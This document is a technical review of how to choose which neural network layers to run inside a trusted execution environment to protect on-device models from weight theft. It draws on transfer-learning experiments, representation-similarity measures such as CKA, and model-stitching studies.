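# Which neural network layers hold a model's private value: transfer-learning evidence for choosing layers to shield

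## Why only some layers are shielded, and what makes a layer worth shielding

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing it through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of numbers called weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are good. The software that runs a network is often public, and its architecture (how many layers it has, their sizes and how they connect) is rarely much of a secret. The weights are the expensive part to produce, and anyone who copies them has a working copy of the network.

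Companies now ship networks on phones, cameras and other devices, partly to avoid sending users' data to a server. Encrypting the model file gives limited protection, because the device must decrypt the weights to use them and its owner can read its memory. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can dump many supposedly protected models from memory once they are decrypted, and that a large share of on-device models have no protection.

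A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a processor whose memory and computation the device's owner cannot read, even with full control of the operating system. Intel's SGX is one implementation, and Arm's TrustZone is the usual one on phones and small devices. A layer is shielded if it runs inside the TEE and exposed if it runs outside, where the owner can copy its weights. If every layer were shielded, an attacker would see only the network's outputs, and the only reason to shield fewer is the overhead of running layers in the TEE.

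### What it costs to hide everything

Running a whole network in a TEE makes it about 50 times slower, according to *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023). The figure comes from *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018), which compared an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) with a single thread of a desktop Intel processor running inside SGX, so it probably reflects the loss of the GPU more than the overhead of isolation. Elsewhere in their paper, Zhang and colleagues cite the same source for a factor of about 30, which suggests treating 50 as an order of magnitude. Even so, Tramèr and Boneh found a TEE two to three orders of magnitude faster than cryptographic methods of outsourcing the computation.

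Memory is the other limit. The SGX processors that Tramèr and Boneh used had 128 MB of protected memory, while VGG16, a standard image classifier, takes about 500 MB. A program that exceeds the protected memory slows down badly as it swaps data in and out. TrustZone typically has even less, 10 to 32 MB according to Moon and colleagues. Language models need far more memory. In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) worked with Llama-3-8B, whose weights fill 8 GB even when compressed, on a class of device that has at most 24 GB in total. Without an accelerator, the model needed 164 seconds to read a prompt of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words).

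Partial shielding is a compromise that keeps a few layers in the TEE and runs the rest on the GPU. It can add very little overhead. *DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) reports an overhead of 3% when only the last layer is hidden.

These limits depend on the hardware, and they are loosening. Wang and colleagues gave the TEE access to the device's neural processing unit, its chip for this arithmetic, and loaded weights into secure memory just before they were needed. Compared with a similar system outside the TEE, their design increased the wait for the first word by an average of 5% to 28%, depending on the model and benchmark, and slowed later words by less than 5%. Moon and colleagues report near-zero overhead for whole networks with a different kind of TEE, built on virtual machines. Neither design protects against physical tampering with the memory, which matters when the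 attacker owns the device. Some GPUs have their own TEEs, but *FlexGE*, by Wu, Machiry and colleagues, puts the price of one, Nvidia's H100, at over 15 times that of a consumer card. Partial shielding was still the mainstream approach for language models on local machines in 2026, according to *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026). *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) gives much the same reasons for it as the 2018 work did: slow arithmetic and memory overhead.

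Many newer systems disguise weights instead of simply exposing them. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes the general scheme. The TEE replaces a weight matrix $W$ with a scrambled version $\widetilde{W}$ and sends it to the GPU. The GPU computes $X\widetilde{W}$ for the input $X$ and returns the result, from which the TEE recovers the true product $XW$. The choice of layers still matters, because every disguised layer adds work for the TEE. In *TensorShield*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) therefore identify the critical blocks of weights before deciding whether to enclose or scramble each one.

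### Where a private model comes from

Few companies train a network from scratch. Most start with one that has already been pretrained on a large, general dataset. For images, this is often ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Developers have released many pretrained networks as public starting models, which anyone can download, including someone trying to steal a company's model.

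Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained network on new data. For example, a hospital supplier might take a public image network, replace the final layer so that it outputs diagnoses instead of ImageNet classes, and continue training on its own scans. The supplier can freeze the copied layers, so that their weights stay the same, or let them change along with the new one. The resulting private model is called the victim model. If every layer was free to change, the private data has affected the weights in all of them. Zhang and colleagues think this is why it is hard to choose which layers to shield after training, since the private weights can't be cleanly separated from the public ones.

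Research on transfer learning, the reuse of a network trained on one task for another, is the usual guide to which layers to shield. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) starts from the observation that the first layer of an image network tends to contain detectors for edges at various angles and for blobs of colour, whatever the network was trained on. The last layer has one output per class and is of little use for other classes. Early layers (near the input) thus compute general features, which serve other tasks about as well as their own, and late layers (near the output) compute features specific to the original task. This suggests exposing the early layers, which anybody could have, and hiding the late ones, which carry the company's own task. Mo and colleagues cite this progression from general to specific features when they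 explain why DarkneTZ protects late layers. Whether the rule is sound depends on what an attacker can do with the exposed layers.

### What the attacker does

Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who controls everything on the device except the TEE. The attacker first infers the victim model's architecture from its exposed part and its outputs. The attacker then downloads a public model with the same or an equivalent architecture and replaces its layers with the victim's exposed ones, so that public weights remain only where the victim's are hidden. Next, the attacker feeds inputs to the victim model, records its outputs, and trains the combined model on those pairs. The accuracy of the resulting surrogate model on the victim's task measures how much the attacker has stolen.

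Zhang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both cap the attacker's queries at about 1% of the size of the victim's training set, or about 500 queries for 50,000 training images. With no cap, an attacker could train a good copy without seeing any weights, so the choice of layers would matter little. Zhang and colleagues also let the attacker see only the label, not the model's confidence in it. All 24 popular Android apps they checked returned labels alone. Language models often reveal more. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that recovered a language model's final-layer weights from its output scores, which makes that layer a poor use of secure memory wherever users can see the scores.

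An attacker may also have no suitable public model. Huang and colleagues test an attacker who knows the architecture of the hidden layers but must train them from random weights, using a far larger set of 51,000 examples. The two attackers can rank the same layers quite differently, because the second must train hidden layers that the first could download.

Instead of stealing the model's abilities, an attacker may want to learn whether a certain record, such as one patient's scan, was in the training data (membership inference), or to see what a user is feeding into the network. Mo and colleagues note that the last layers reveal the most about membership, whereas the outputs of the first layers reveal the most about the input. This is why earlier designs for cloud servers put the first layers in the TEE, to hide users' pictures from the server's operator. Tramèr and Boneh likewise protected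 inputs while leaving the weights exposed to the GPU. On a user's own device, there is no reason to hide the user's inputs from the owner. A system such as DarkneTZ, which shields late layers, or Serdab, which shields early ones, may therefore protect well against one of these attacks and badly against another.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Arguments about which layers to hide lean on four properties of a layer, often as if they were one.

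Transfer experiments measure how general a layer's features are across tasks. Yosinski and colleagues call features learned on task A general to the extent that they work for task B, so the same layer can be general with respect to one task and specific with respect to another. A general layer can still be private, because a company that trained its network from scratch on rare data could have early layers that serve many tasks and that nobody else has. Their reusability would make them more attractive to a thief.

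Measuring how much fine-tuning changed a layer means comparing it with one particular public model. If the weights are identical to the public ones, hiding them achieves nothing against an attacker who can identify and download that model. A small change is harder to judge, because the distance between weights is a poor guide to their effect. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) trained a small network to read handwritten digits, then reset its layers one at a time to their values before training. The damage from a reset had no obvious relation to how far the layer's weights had moved. That network started from random weights rather than a pretrained model, so the result is a reason for caution about fine-tuning rather than direct evidence.

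Such a reset tests how important a layer is to the model's function. That paper calls a layer "critical" if accuracy collapses when the experimenter resets it, and "ambient" if little changes. But nobody retrains the network after the reset, and an attacker would. The test measures how much accuracy the model loses when a layer is missing, while a defender needs to know how much an attacker would lose after replacing that layer. Sun and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to choose weights by importance alone. The method favoured weights that an attacker could easily retrain, and others that the public model already supplied.

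The remaining factor is how hard the shielded layers are to relearn, which depends on the number of labels available, the surrounding layers and the initial weights used in place of the missing ones. More specific layers are not necessarily harder to relearn. Yosinski and colleagues found that the last one or two layers of their network, the most specific ones, were easy to relearn on top of the rest, and that the difficulty was in the middle layers. However, they had a full training set, and a thief with 500 labels may struggle to relearn even a final layer.

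The last of the four comes closest to what a defender should care about, provided that "relearn" includes downloading. Only weights that the attacker cannot easily replace are worth putting in the TEE, even among weights that exist purely because of private data. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) deals with adapters, small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning trains while leaving the original network unchanged. The common defence puts all the adapters in the TEE, but traffic in and out of it is slow, so AegisGuard shields only those that matter for model stealing.

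### Measuring what a choice of layers achieves

Whole-model shielding does not drive a surrogate's accuracy to zero, since the attacker still has the public model and the answers. It sets the standard that partial shielding tries to match. A natural score for any choice of layers is then the share of that protection which it delivers, the gap closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{A_{\text{none}} - A_{\text{choice}}}{A_{\text{none}} - A_{\text{all}}}$$

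Here the $A$ terms are the accuracy of the attacker's surrogate with nothing shielded, with the chosen layers shielded, and with everything shielded. A value of 0 means the shielding was useless, and 1 (or 100%) means it was as good as hiding the whole model.

Zhang and colleagues report a different number, the surrogate's accuracy divided by its accuracy under whole-model shielding. This ratio is hard to compare across tasks because the baselines differ. When ResNet18, a common image network, was trained on CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes, the surrogate scored 81.63% with nothing shielded and 15.41% with everything shielded. With the same architecture on UTKFace, a set of face photographs, it scored 90.78% and 45.41%. A ratio of 2 would mean that the defence failed completely on UTKFace, closing none of the gap between the two scores. On CIFAR-100 it would be a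 fair success, since about 77% of the gap would be closed.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a public network with its first layer frozen. The attacker's surrogate reaches 90% accuracy with nothing shielded and 40% with everything shielded, a gap of 50 points. The first layer is important, since resetting it drops the victim's accuracy to chance, but it is also public. If the company shields only that layer, the attacker substitutes the public copy, trains briefly and gets 89%, with the one-point drop due to random variation in training. The gap closed is (90 − 89) / 50, or 2%. If the company instead shielded a middle layer that fine-tuning had changed heavily, and the attacker reached only 60%, the gap closed would be 60%.

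Without a public model, the attacker must start every hidden layer from random weights, and whole-model shielding holds the surrogate to 10%. Hiding only the first layer might then leave the attacker at 50%, which closes (90 − 50) / (90 − 10), or half, of the gap. The victim's weights are the same with or without the public model.

The score applies to a set of layers and is not the sum of scores for the individual layers. An attacker may find either of two layers easy to replace when the other is exposed, but find both hard to replace when both are hidden. Finding the best set by trial would mean training a surrogate for every combination, which is over a million for a 20-layer network, and Sun and colleagues call such a search infeasible for networks in real use. Designers instead estimate a layer's value with methods that need less computation, the oldest of which relies on the general-to-specific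 picture.

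## The 2014 ImageNet experiment that measured general and specific layers

By 2014, few researchers had studied the transition from general to specific layers in any detail. Yosinski and colleagues measured it by moving layers from one trained network into another and recording how much accuracy the second network lost.

They divided the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into two halves, A and B, each with 500 classes and about 645,000 images. They trained one eight-layer network on each half and called the results baseA and baseB. The architecture was AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet competition in 2012. They then chose a layer n between 1 and 7 and built four more networks. With n = 3, these are:

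- **B3B**, which keeps the first three layers of baseB, frozen. Layers 4 to 8 start again from random weights and train on B, the same data as before.
- **A3B**, which takes its first three layers from baseA, also frozen. Layers 4 to 8 again start from random weights and train on B.
- **B3B+**, which is B3B with nothing frozen, so the copied layers go on learning.
- **A3B+**, which is A3B with nothing frozen.

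A3B is the network of interest. If it does as well as baseB, then the first three layers of baseA serve B's classes as well as B's own layers do. A low score is harder to read. Cutting a trained network in two and regrowing the upper part might do damage in itself, even when the task stays the same. B3B measures that damage, so the loss at any layer n splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\text{baseB} - \text{A}n\text{B}}_{\text{total loss}} = \underbrace{(\text{baseB} - \text{B}n\text{B})}_{\text{damage from the cut}} + \underbrace{(\text{B}n\text{B} - \text{A}n\text{B})}_{\text{specificity to A}}$$

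Each name here stands for that network's accuracy on B. Yosinski and colleagues used four random splits and transferred layers in both directions. Training a single network took about nine and a half days on the GPUs of the time, so each layer has only a few results.

### Where the accuracy went

baseB classified 62.5% of its validation images correctly. BnB did just as well when it kept one or two layers. It did worse with three, clearly worse with four or five, and had nearly recovered by six and seven.

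This drop in performance was unexpected because the task had not changed and the frozen layers had been part of a good solution. Yosinski and colleagues attribute it to co-adaptation. Layers that train together come to depend on each other in complicated ways, and training the new upper layers alone cannot recover that arrangement while the lower ones stay fixed. Close to the output, there is either less co-adaptation or less to relearn. With the copied layers unfrozen, BnB+ scored about the same as baseB wherever the cut was.

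In AnB, layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly. Layer 3 showed a slight drop and layers 4 to 7 a larger one, which reached 8 percentage points by layer 7. Most of the loss at layers 3, 4 and 5 came from broken co-adaptation, since the BnB control, which kept the same task, lost accuracy there too. Specificity accounted for most of the loss only at layers 6 and 7. Without the control, the specific layers would have seemed to begin around the middle of the network.

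AnB+ outperformed baseB by an average of 1.6% over all seven cuts and 2.1% when it kept at least five layers. Longer training does not explain this, because BnB+ trained for just as long and did not improve. Yosinski and colleagues suggest that something learned from A survives 450,000 further training steps on B.

### Distant tasks and random weights

Two random halves of ImageNet are similar tasks. Each gets six or seven of the dataset's 13 kinds of cat, for example. For a harder test, Yosinski and colleagues put 551 classes of man-made things in one half and 449 classes of natural things in the other, sorting 68 ambiguous classes by hand. Frozen transfer lost 25 points by layer 7, compared with 8 for the random split, and the gap between the two splits widened with depth. They plot no BnB control for the man-made/natural split, but cutting the network at layer 7 did little damage in the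 random split, so most of the extra 17 points is probably due to specificity.

Yosinski and colleagues also tried freezing the first n layers at random, untrained weights. Accuracy fell quickly with one and two such layers and was close to chance with three or more. Earlier work on networks of two or three layers had found random filters almost as good as trained ones, and Yosinski and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might have made theirs work. Still, the result indicates that although the early layers may be much the same from one image task to the next, a network has to learn them or copy them from a trained network.

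An attacker with no public model might be able to build serviceable early layers from a modest number of photographs, without querying the victim model. Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, set the weights of an 11-layer network from 10,000 unlabelled photographs. Their method goes through the network layer by layer and keeps the directions in which each layer's input varies most. When they froze the first five layers and trained the rest to classify images, accuracy fell only a little, but it fell sharply when they froze five layers with random weights. They had fixed the network's edge-detecting filters in advance, which gave the early layers a head start.

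### Reading the four networks as attackers

Yosinski and colleagues were not studying model theft, so applying their design to it is an inference. If baseB is the victim model and baseA is a public one, BnB resembles the model an attacker would build by copying the victim's exposed first n layers and relearning the shielded ones from labelled data. AnB resembles the model an attacker would build if the first n layers were hidden too, using baseA's first n layers in their place.

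| Network | Source of the first n layers | Attacker it resembles | Accuracy compared with baseB |
|---|---|---|---|
| BnB | Victim, frozen | Copies the exposed early layers, relearns the rest | Equal at n = 1 and 2, lower in the middle, nearly equal at 6 and 7 |
| AnB | Public model, frozen | Sees no victim layers, borrows public early layers | Nearly equal at n = 1 and 2, 8 points lower at 7 |
| BnB+ | Victim, trainable | As BnB, but retrains everything | About equal at every n |
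| AnB+ | Public model, trainable | As AnB, but retrains everything | 1.6% higher on average |

The difference between BnB and AnB, the specificity term in the equation, estimates what a defender gains by hiding the first n layers as well as the later ones. It is close to zero at n = 1 and n = 2, which is the experiment's best evidence for leaving early layers exposed. It reaches most of 8 points at n = 7, but that is the gain from hiding all seven layers, not the seventh alone.

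In this analogy, baseA is the public model and baseB is the victim, but each started from its own random weights. A fine-tuned victim would be closer to the public model, so the public model's early layers should fit it at least as well as baseA's fitted B.

A more serious gap is that both attackers must relearn the late layers, so none of the 2014 networks corresponds to a defender who hides only the early layers. An attacker facing that defence would have to join public early layers to the victim's late layers, which had co-adapted with different early layers. The BnB results suggest that such a join could lower accuracy in the middle of the network, though the attacker could fine-tune across it. The experiment therefore shows that hiding early layers adds little once the late ones are hidden, but not what hiding early layers achieves on its own.

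A real attacker also has no reason to keep the copied layers frozen. BnB+, which fine-tunes them, recovered base accuracy at every cut, even those where BnB had failed. At n = 1, the copy was as accurate as the original although only one of the victim's eight layers was copied. Hiding late layers therefore gives no protection against an attacker with enough data.

The exposed layers contribute little to the attacker's success, however, because the same 645,000 images were enough to train baseB from scratch. AnB+ even beat BnB+ by 1.4% on average, so this attacker would do slightly better with the public model's layers than with stolen ones. Shielding every layer would therefore leave the surrogate at least as accurate as shielding none. Although the experiment can measure how well a public layer substitutes for a private one, it can't be used to measure how much protection a shielding scheme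 gives.

### When the attacker has less data

An attacker limited to 1% of the training set would have about 6,450 labels for half B, or 13 per class. In their supplement, Yosinski and colleagues trained AlexNet from scratch on progressively smaller subsets of ImageNet, using all 1,000 classes. Accuracy was 55% with up to 1,300 images per class and 38% with 250, but stayed at chance with 100, 50, 25, 10 or 5. They used a shortened training schedule and attribute the chance-level results to poor convergence, so the exact threshold may not mean much. But 13 images per class is well within the range where training from scratch failed, so whether the attacker's copy works at all depends on the borrowed weights, public or stolen.

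The best place to cut a network also depends on the amount of training data. In *Optimal transfer protocol by incremental layer defrosting*, Gerace, Doimo and colleagues (2023) froze the first layers of a pretrained network, retrained the others from random weights, and repeated this at many depths. They tested transfer from ImageNet to breast cancer images and from synthetic pictures to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In both cases, the best number of layers to keep fell as the training set grew. With 5,000 breast cancer images per class, the best cut did about as well as the usual practice of retraining only the last layer did with ten times as many.

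Greater similarity between the tasks, by contrast, favoured keeping more layers. When the synthetic pictures closely imitated CIFAR-10 and there were only 128 training images per class, keeping almost every layer worked best. With the full dataset, retraining all of them worked best. When the pictures matched little more than the average colours of each class, keeping any layers did harm even with few images.

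When someone copying a private model has few labels, trained late layers are more valuable to them if those layers fit the task, and no layers fit it better than the victim's own. This is a stronger reason to hide late layers than anything in the 2014 results, but it is still an inference, because Gerace and colleagues did not simulate theft either.

Later work has also qualified the finding that AnB+ improves slightly as it keeps more layers. The survey *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022) describes repetitions of the random-split experiment in which keeping more layers did not generally improve results once the training settings were tuned. It says the original finding became popular because people applied settings from one large, closely related pair of tasks to many other kinds of tasks. It also notes that Yosinski and colleagues never fine-tuned across the man-made/natural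 split, so the 25-point loss applies only to frozen layers.

*Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) tested a more modern network on four datasets. On three of them, the best results came from reinitializing at least one block of layers in addition to the final layer. An attacker may therefore do better by discarding a public model's last layers than by keeping them, so an evaluation in which the attacker always keeps them could overstate a shielding scheme's strength.

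### Repetitions on equations and radar images

AlexNet is a small convolutional network by current standards, and ImageNet covers only one kind of data. The closest repetition in another field is by Magill, Qureshi and de Haan (2018), in *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations*. Their networks had four hidden layers and learned to solve Poisson's equation, which here gives the electric potential around a charge inside a square. Each position of the charge was a separate task. They ran all four treatments and divided the error of the frozen transfer network by the error of its frozen control, so a ratio of 1 would mean a perfectly general layer.

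The ratio was about 5 for the first two layers, which was within the margin of error of 1, and roughly 100,000 for the fourth. The third layer's ratio depended on the network's width. It fell from about 64 with 8 neurons per layer to 18 with 16, and the layer became still more general in wider networks. The progression from general to specific thus appeared in a network with no images and no convolutions. Magill and colleagues saw possible signs of co-adaptation only in their narrowest networks, and fine-tuned transfer brought no improvement over the control. The effect of width makes it harder to set a fixed rule about which layers to hide, because the same layer became more general in wider networks trained on the same task.

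A second repetition used far less data, which is closer to a thief's situation. In *What, Where and How to Transfer in SAR Target Recognition*, Huang, Pan and Lei (2019) trained networks to distinguish three types of ship in satellite radar images, with 100 training images of each type. AlexNet's convolutional layers reached 84.4% accuracy when trained from scratch on these images. Copying the first layer from an ImageNet network and freezing it raised accuracy to 89.0%. Copying and freezing two to four layers gave between 84.7% and 85.8%, and five layers gave 77.7%.

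Layers from a network trained on radar images of military vehicles transferred better. Accuracy was 90.8% with two frozen layers and 85.1% with five. The first layer was therefore general across photographs and radar, while the higher layers were more useful when the source images were more like the target images, much as in the man-made/natural split. Unlike in the 2014 experiment, the second layer did not transfer from photographs as well as the first. When the experimenters kept the lower layers of a network trained on the ships themselves and retrained the layers above, accuracy barely changed, so they ignored co-adaptation. With only 346 test images, one percentage point is three or four ships, so the experiment could easily have missed small effects.

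Language networks from before the transformer fit the pattern in their first and last layers. *How Transferable are Neural Networks in NLP Applications?* (2016) found that the output layer was specific to its dataset, and that the word embeddings (the first layer, which turns words into lists of numbers) were likely to transfer even between tasks with different meanings. Whether transfer worked overall depended largely on how similar the tasks were in meaning.

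One result from physics goes against the pattern. Subel, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the physics of transfer learning a data-driven subgrid-scale closure*, adapted an 11-layer convolutional network from one turbulent flow to another by retraining a single layer with a tenth of the original amount of data. Layer 2 was the best one to retrain in all three pairs of flows they tried. In one pair, retraining layer 10 was completely ineffective because the large-scale structure of the flow had changed and the deep layers could not learn the change.

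This test identifies which layer most needs to adapt, whereas Yosinski and colleagues tested which layers work unchanged, so their results do not directly contradict each other. But if a company adapted a public network to its own data in this way, its private training would be in an early layer, and a rule that leaves early layers unshielded would expose it. Strange-looking input alone does not produce this reversal, since the first layer learned from photographs also worked on radar images of ships. Subel and colleagues predict which layer to retrain by comparing the range of spatial scales in the old and new data. They note that the usual advice comes from still images, which often lack the continuous range of scales found in turbulence.

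## Comparing the internal representations of separately trained networks

A company could test whether a public network already supplies one of its layers by repeating the 2014 procedure, but it would have to train a new network for every layer. Running the same inputs through the company's network and the public one, then comparing what their layers compute, takes much less computation. If the public network's layer responds to the inputs in essentially the same way as the company's layer, hiding the company's layer keeps little secret.

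Researchers compare separately trained networks by their activations, the numbers that a layer's neurons output. A layer's activations over a set of inputs make up its representation of those inputs. Comparing the weights directly does not work, because two networks that start from different random weights can learn the same features and store them in a different order. For example, neuron 5 in one network can represent the same feature as neuron 212 in the other.

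### Centred kernel alignment

The most popular measure of similarity is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed for this purpose in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Suppose two networks process the same inputs. Let $X$ be a table of one layer's activations in the first network, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let $Y$ be the same for a layer of the second. After subtracting its mean from every column, linear CKA is

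$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator is large when neurons in one network rise and fall together with neurons in the other, and the denominator scales the result to between 0 and 1.

For example, take four photographs: a cat indoors, a cat outdoors, a dog indoors and a dog outdoors. In the first network, one neuron outputs 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and another outputs 1 for indoors and −1 for outdoors. The second network has the same two features in the opposite order and at twice the strength:

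$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\\-1&1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix}\qquad Y=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\-2&2\\2&-2\\-2&-2\end{pmatrix}\qquad Y^\top X=\begin{pmatrix}0&8\\8&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The numerator is 8² + 8² = 128. The denominator is √32 × √512, which is also 128, so CKA is 1 even though the neurons differ in order and strength. If the second network had only a cat/dog neuron, with outputs 1, 1, −1 and −1, the numerator would be 16, the denominator √32 × 4, and CKA about 0.71.

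Rotating all the activations together also leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching them more in some directions than in others changes it. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity because they had proved that a measure unaffected by every reversible linear change cannot tell layers apart when the layers have at least as many neurons as there are inputs.

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tests similarity measures on ten networks with the same architecture, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. For each layer, the most similar layer in each of the other networks should be the one in the same position. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) identified that layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 15.1% for the better version of SVCCA, an older measure.

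### Which layers agree, and which settle first

Kornblith and colleagues then compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100. The early layers were similar across the two datasets, but the late layers were not. Untrained networks were much less similar to either, so the similarity came from training and not just from the shared architecture. Yosinski and colleagues found the same pattern by transferring layers. However, the two datasets are much alike, and the early layers of a network trained on X-rays, for example, might be less similar.

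Even networks trained on the same data shared only part of what their layers computed. The shared part lay mostly in the directions along which activations varied most. In the next-to-last layer of two CIFAR-10 networks, it covered about 10 of 64 dimensions, which matches the number of classes.

SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) has been more useful for following one network through training. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method, which has two steps. The first keeps only the most important directions in each layer's activations, enough to explain 99% of their variation. The second finds the linear transformations that best align the two sets of directions. The similarity score is the average correlation between the aligned pairs.

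Raghu and colleagues compared each layer during training on CIFAR-10 with its final state. Layers near the input settled first and later ones followed, except for the very top layers. The team used this to save computation by freezing layers one by one during training, starting at the input, and accuracy on new images appeared to improve.

Early settling suggests that a layer is fairly easy to learn, and so perhaps easy for an attacker to relearn. It doesn't show that anyone else has the layer, because this comparison involves only one network.

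### Vision transformers

The same caution applies to a well-known result about transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches, and its attention layers let each patch draw on information from all the others. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) used CKA to compare every pair of layers within a vision transformer, and did the same for ResNets. The ResNets divided into distinct stages, with early layers quite unlike late ones. Similarity was much more uniform in the vision transformers, where early and late layers had a lot in common.

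The similarity between layers in vision transformers came mainly from skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that information can pass through unchanged. ResNets also have skip connections, but those in vision transformers carry more of the signal. Transformers trained without the skip connections in one block had little similarity between the layers before that block and the layers after it.

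This result weakens the assumption that depth neatly separates general features from specific ones. In a transformer, much of what a late layer outputs is carried over from earlier layers. The result does not show that a vision transformer's late layers are as public as its early ones, since the comparison was between layers of the same model.

There was also evidence that a transformer's early layers can take a lot of data to reproduce. In the two largest models, early layers learned to attend to nearby patches when pretraining used about 300 million images. With ImageNet alone they did not, and the models performed much worse. A thief without a suitable public model would have far less data than ImageNet contains.

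### Whether similar layers are interchangeable

Using these scores to choose layers assumes that a similar layer would also work as a replacement. In support of this assumption, Magill and colleagues argue that if one representation works well for many tasks, networks trained on those tasks should tend to find it. They tested this with their equation-solving networks by comparing an SVCCA-based score with the results of transferring layers at four network widths. The two methods agreed on which layers were general and how that changed with width, and the similarity score was several orders of magnitude faster to compute. However, the networks were small and their tasks were closely related.

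CKA has failed harder tests, including one in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted directions from the last-layer activations of BERT, an early transformer language model, starting with those that varied least. They then trained a simple classifier on what remained to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative. The change measured by CKA did not exceed the normal difference between two BERT models trained from different random weights until 97% of the directions had been deleted. By then, the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%.

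This could happen in the cat and dog example if the first network's cat/dog neuron were ten times as strong as its indoor/outdoor neuron. Deleting the indoor/outdoor neuron would leave a layer that could not distinguish indoors from outdoors, yet its CKA with the original would be above 0.999. If a company's private task depends on a weak signal like this, a public layer could look almost identical to the private one and still be a poor substitute. The orthogonal Procrustes distance measures how far apart two representations remain after the best possible rotation. Ding and colleagues found that it detected the damage to BERT somewhat sooner than CKA, at about 85% of directions and 70% accuracy.

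Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, found a problem with using CKA to compare early layers. They compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with one that had memorized random labels and with an untrained one. Early-layer CKA was fairly high in both comparisons, although the filters looked drastically different and were not equally useful. This result is hard to reconcile with the low similarity to untrained networks that Kornblith and colleagues reported. It also makes a high early-layer score weak evidence for leaving a layer exposed.

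CKA can also be low when layers are interchangeable. Davari and colleagues shifted the activations for one group of images in a network's last hidden layer, in a direction that kept the classes just as easy to separate. CKA between the original and shifted versions dropped to nearly 0, while a single classifier still sorted both with over 90% accuracy. Moving the activations for one image far enough also caused a large drop. They could even retrain a network to make its grid of similarity scores resemble a goblin, or to make all its layers score as similar, which lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points.

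*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the standard version of CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random data when neurons greatly outnumber test inputs. Early convolutional layers often have the most neurons, so a company that tested a few hundred images without applying the available correction could overestimate how public those layers are.

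### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching tests replacement more directly. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, took the first $\ell$ layers of a trained network B and the remaining layers of a trained network A. They joined them with one small trainable layer $s$, the stitch, and kept everything else frozen. The stitching penalty is the resulting increase in error:

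$$\text{penalty}_\ell=\min_s \mathcal{L}\big(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ B_{\le \ell}\big)-\mathcal{L}(A)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on A's task, and $\circ$ means that each part feeds its output to the part on its left. For convolutional networks, the stitch can mix the features at each position in the image but cannot combine neighbouring positions. This restriction is meant to let the stitch translate between the networks without learning the task itself. To check this, the experimenters stitched an untrained front onto a trained network, and the penalty was high, especially at later layers.

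This arrangement represents a defender who hides only the early layers, a case the 2014 experiment did not include. If A is the victim model and B is a public one, the stitched network is what an attacker could build against that defence. A low penalty means hiding those layers alone would achieve little.

Penalties were generally low when both networks had learned the same task. For pairs of CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their starting weights, including a pair of vision transformers, the penalty was at most about 3 percentage points at any layer. On ImageNet, fronts trained without labels could replace those of a conventionally trained network with a penalty of up to 5 points. In a similar CIFAR-10 test, CKA between the two kinds of network ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but the penalty never exceeded 3 points. A defender who relied on CKA would have thought some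 of those layers were much harder to replace than they were.

An attacker's public model will usually have learned a different task. The closest test of this used layers from networks trained on CIFAR-10 images with less informative labels, either just "animal" or "object", or labels of which 10% or 50% were random. The first half of these networks' layers worked as well as the original network's own, and only the later layers were worse. When all the labels were random, even the first half was worse. Hiding only the early layers of an image classifier is therefore likely to be a weak defence if the attacker has a decent public model for similar images.

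Bansal and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. They stitched the front layers of networks trained on 5,000, 10,000 or 25,000 images to a network trained on 10,000. The amount of data made little difference in the first few layers, but in the middle layers performance fell rapidly with fewer images. They then trained the first three and last three layers on just 5,000 images, froze them, and trained the middle on the whole dataset. The resulting network's accuracy was within 2% of the original's. So the middle layers may be the hardest to rebuild for an attacker with few labels. This fits the 2014 results, although Yosinski and colleagues attributed them to co-adaptation rather than a shortage of data.

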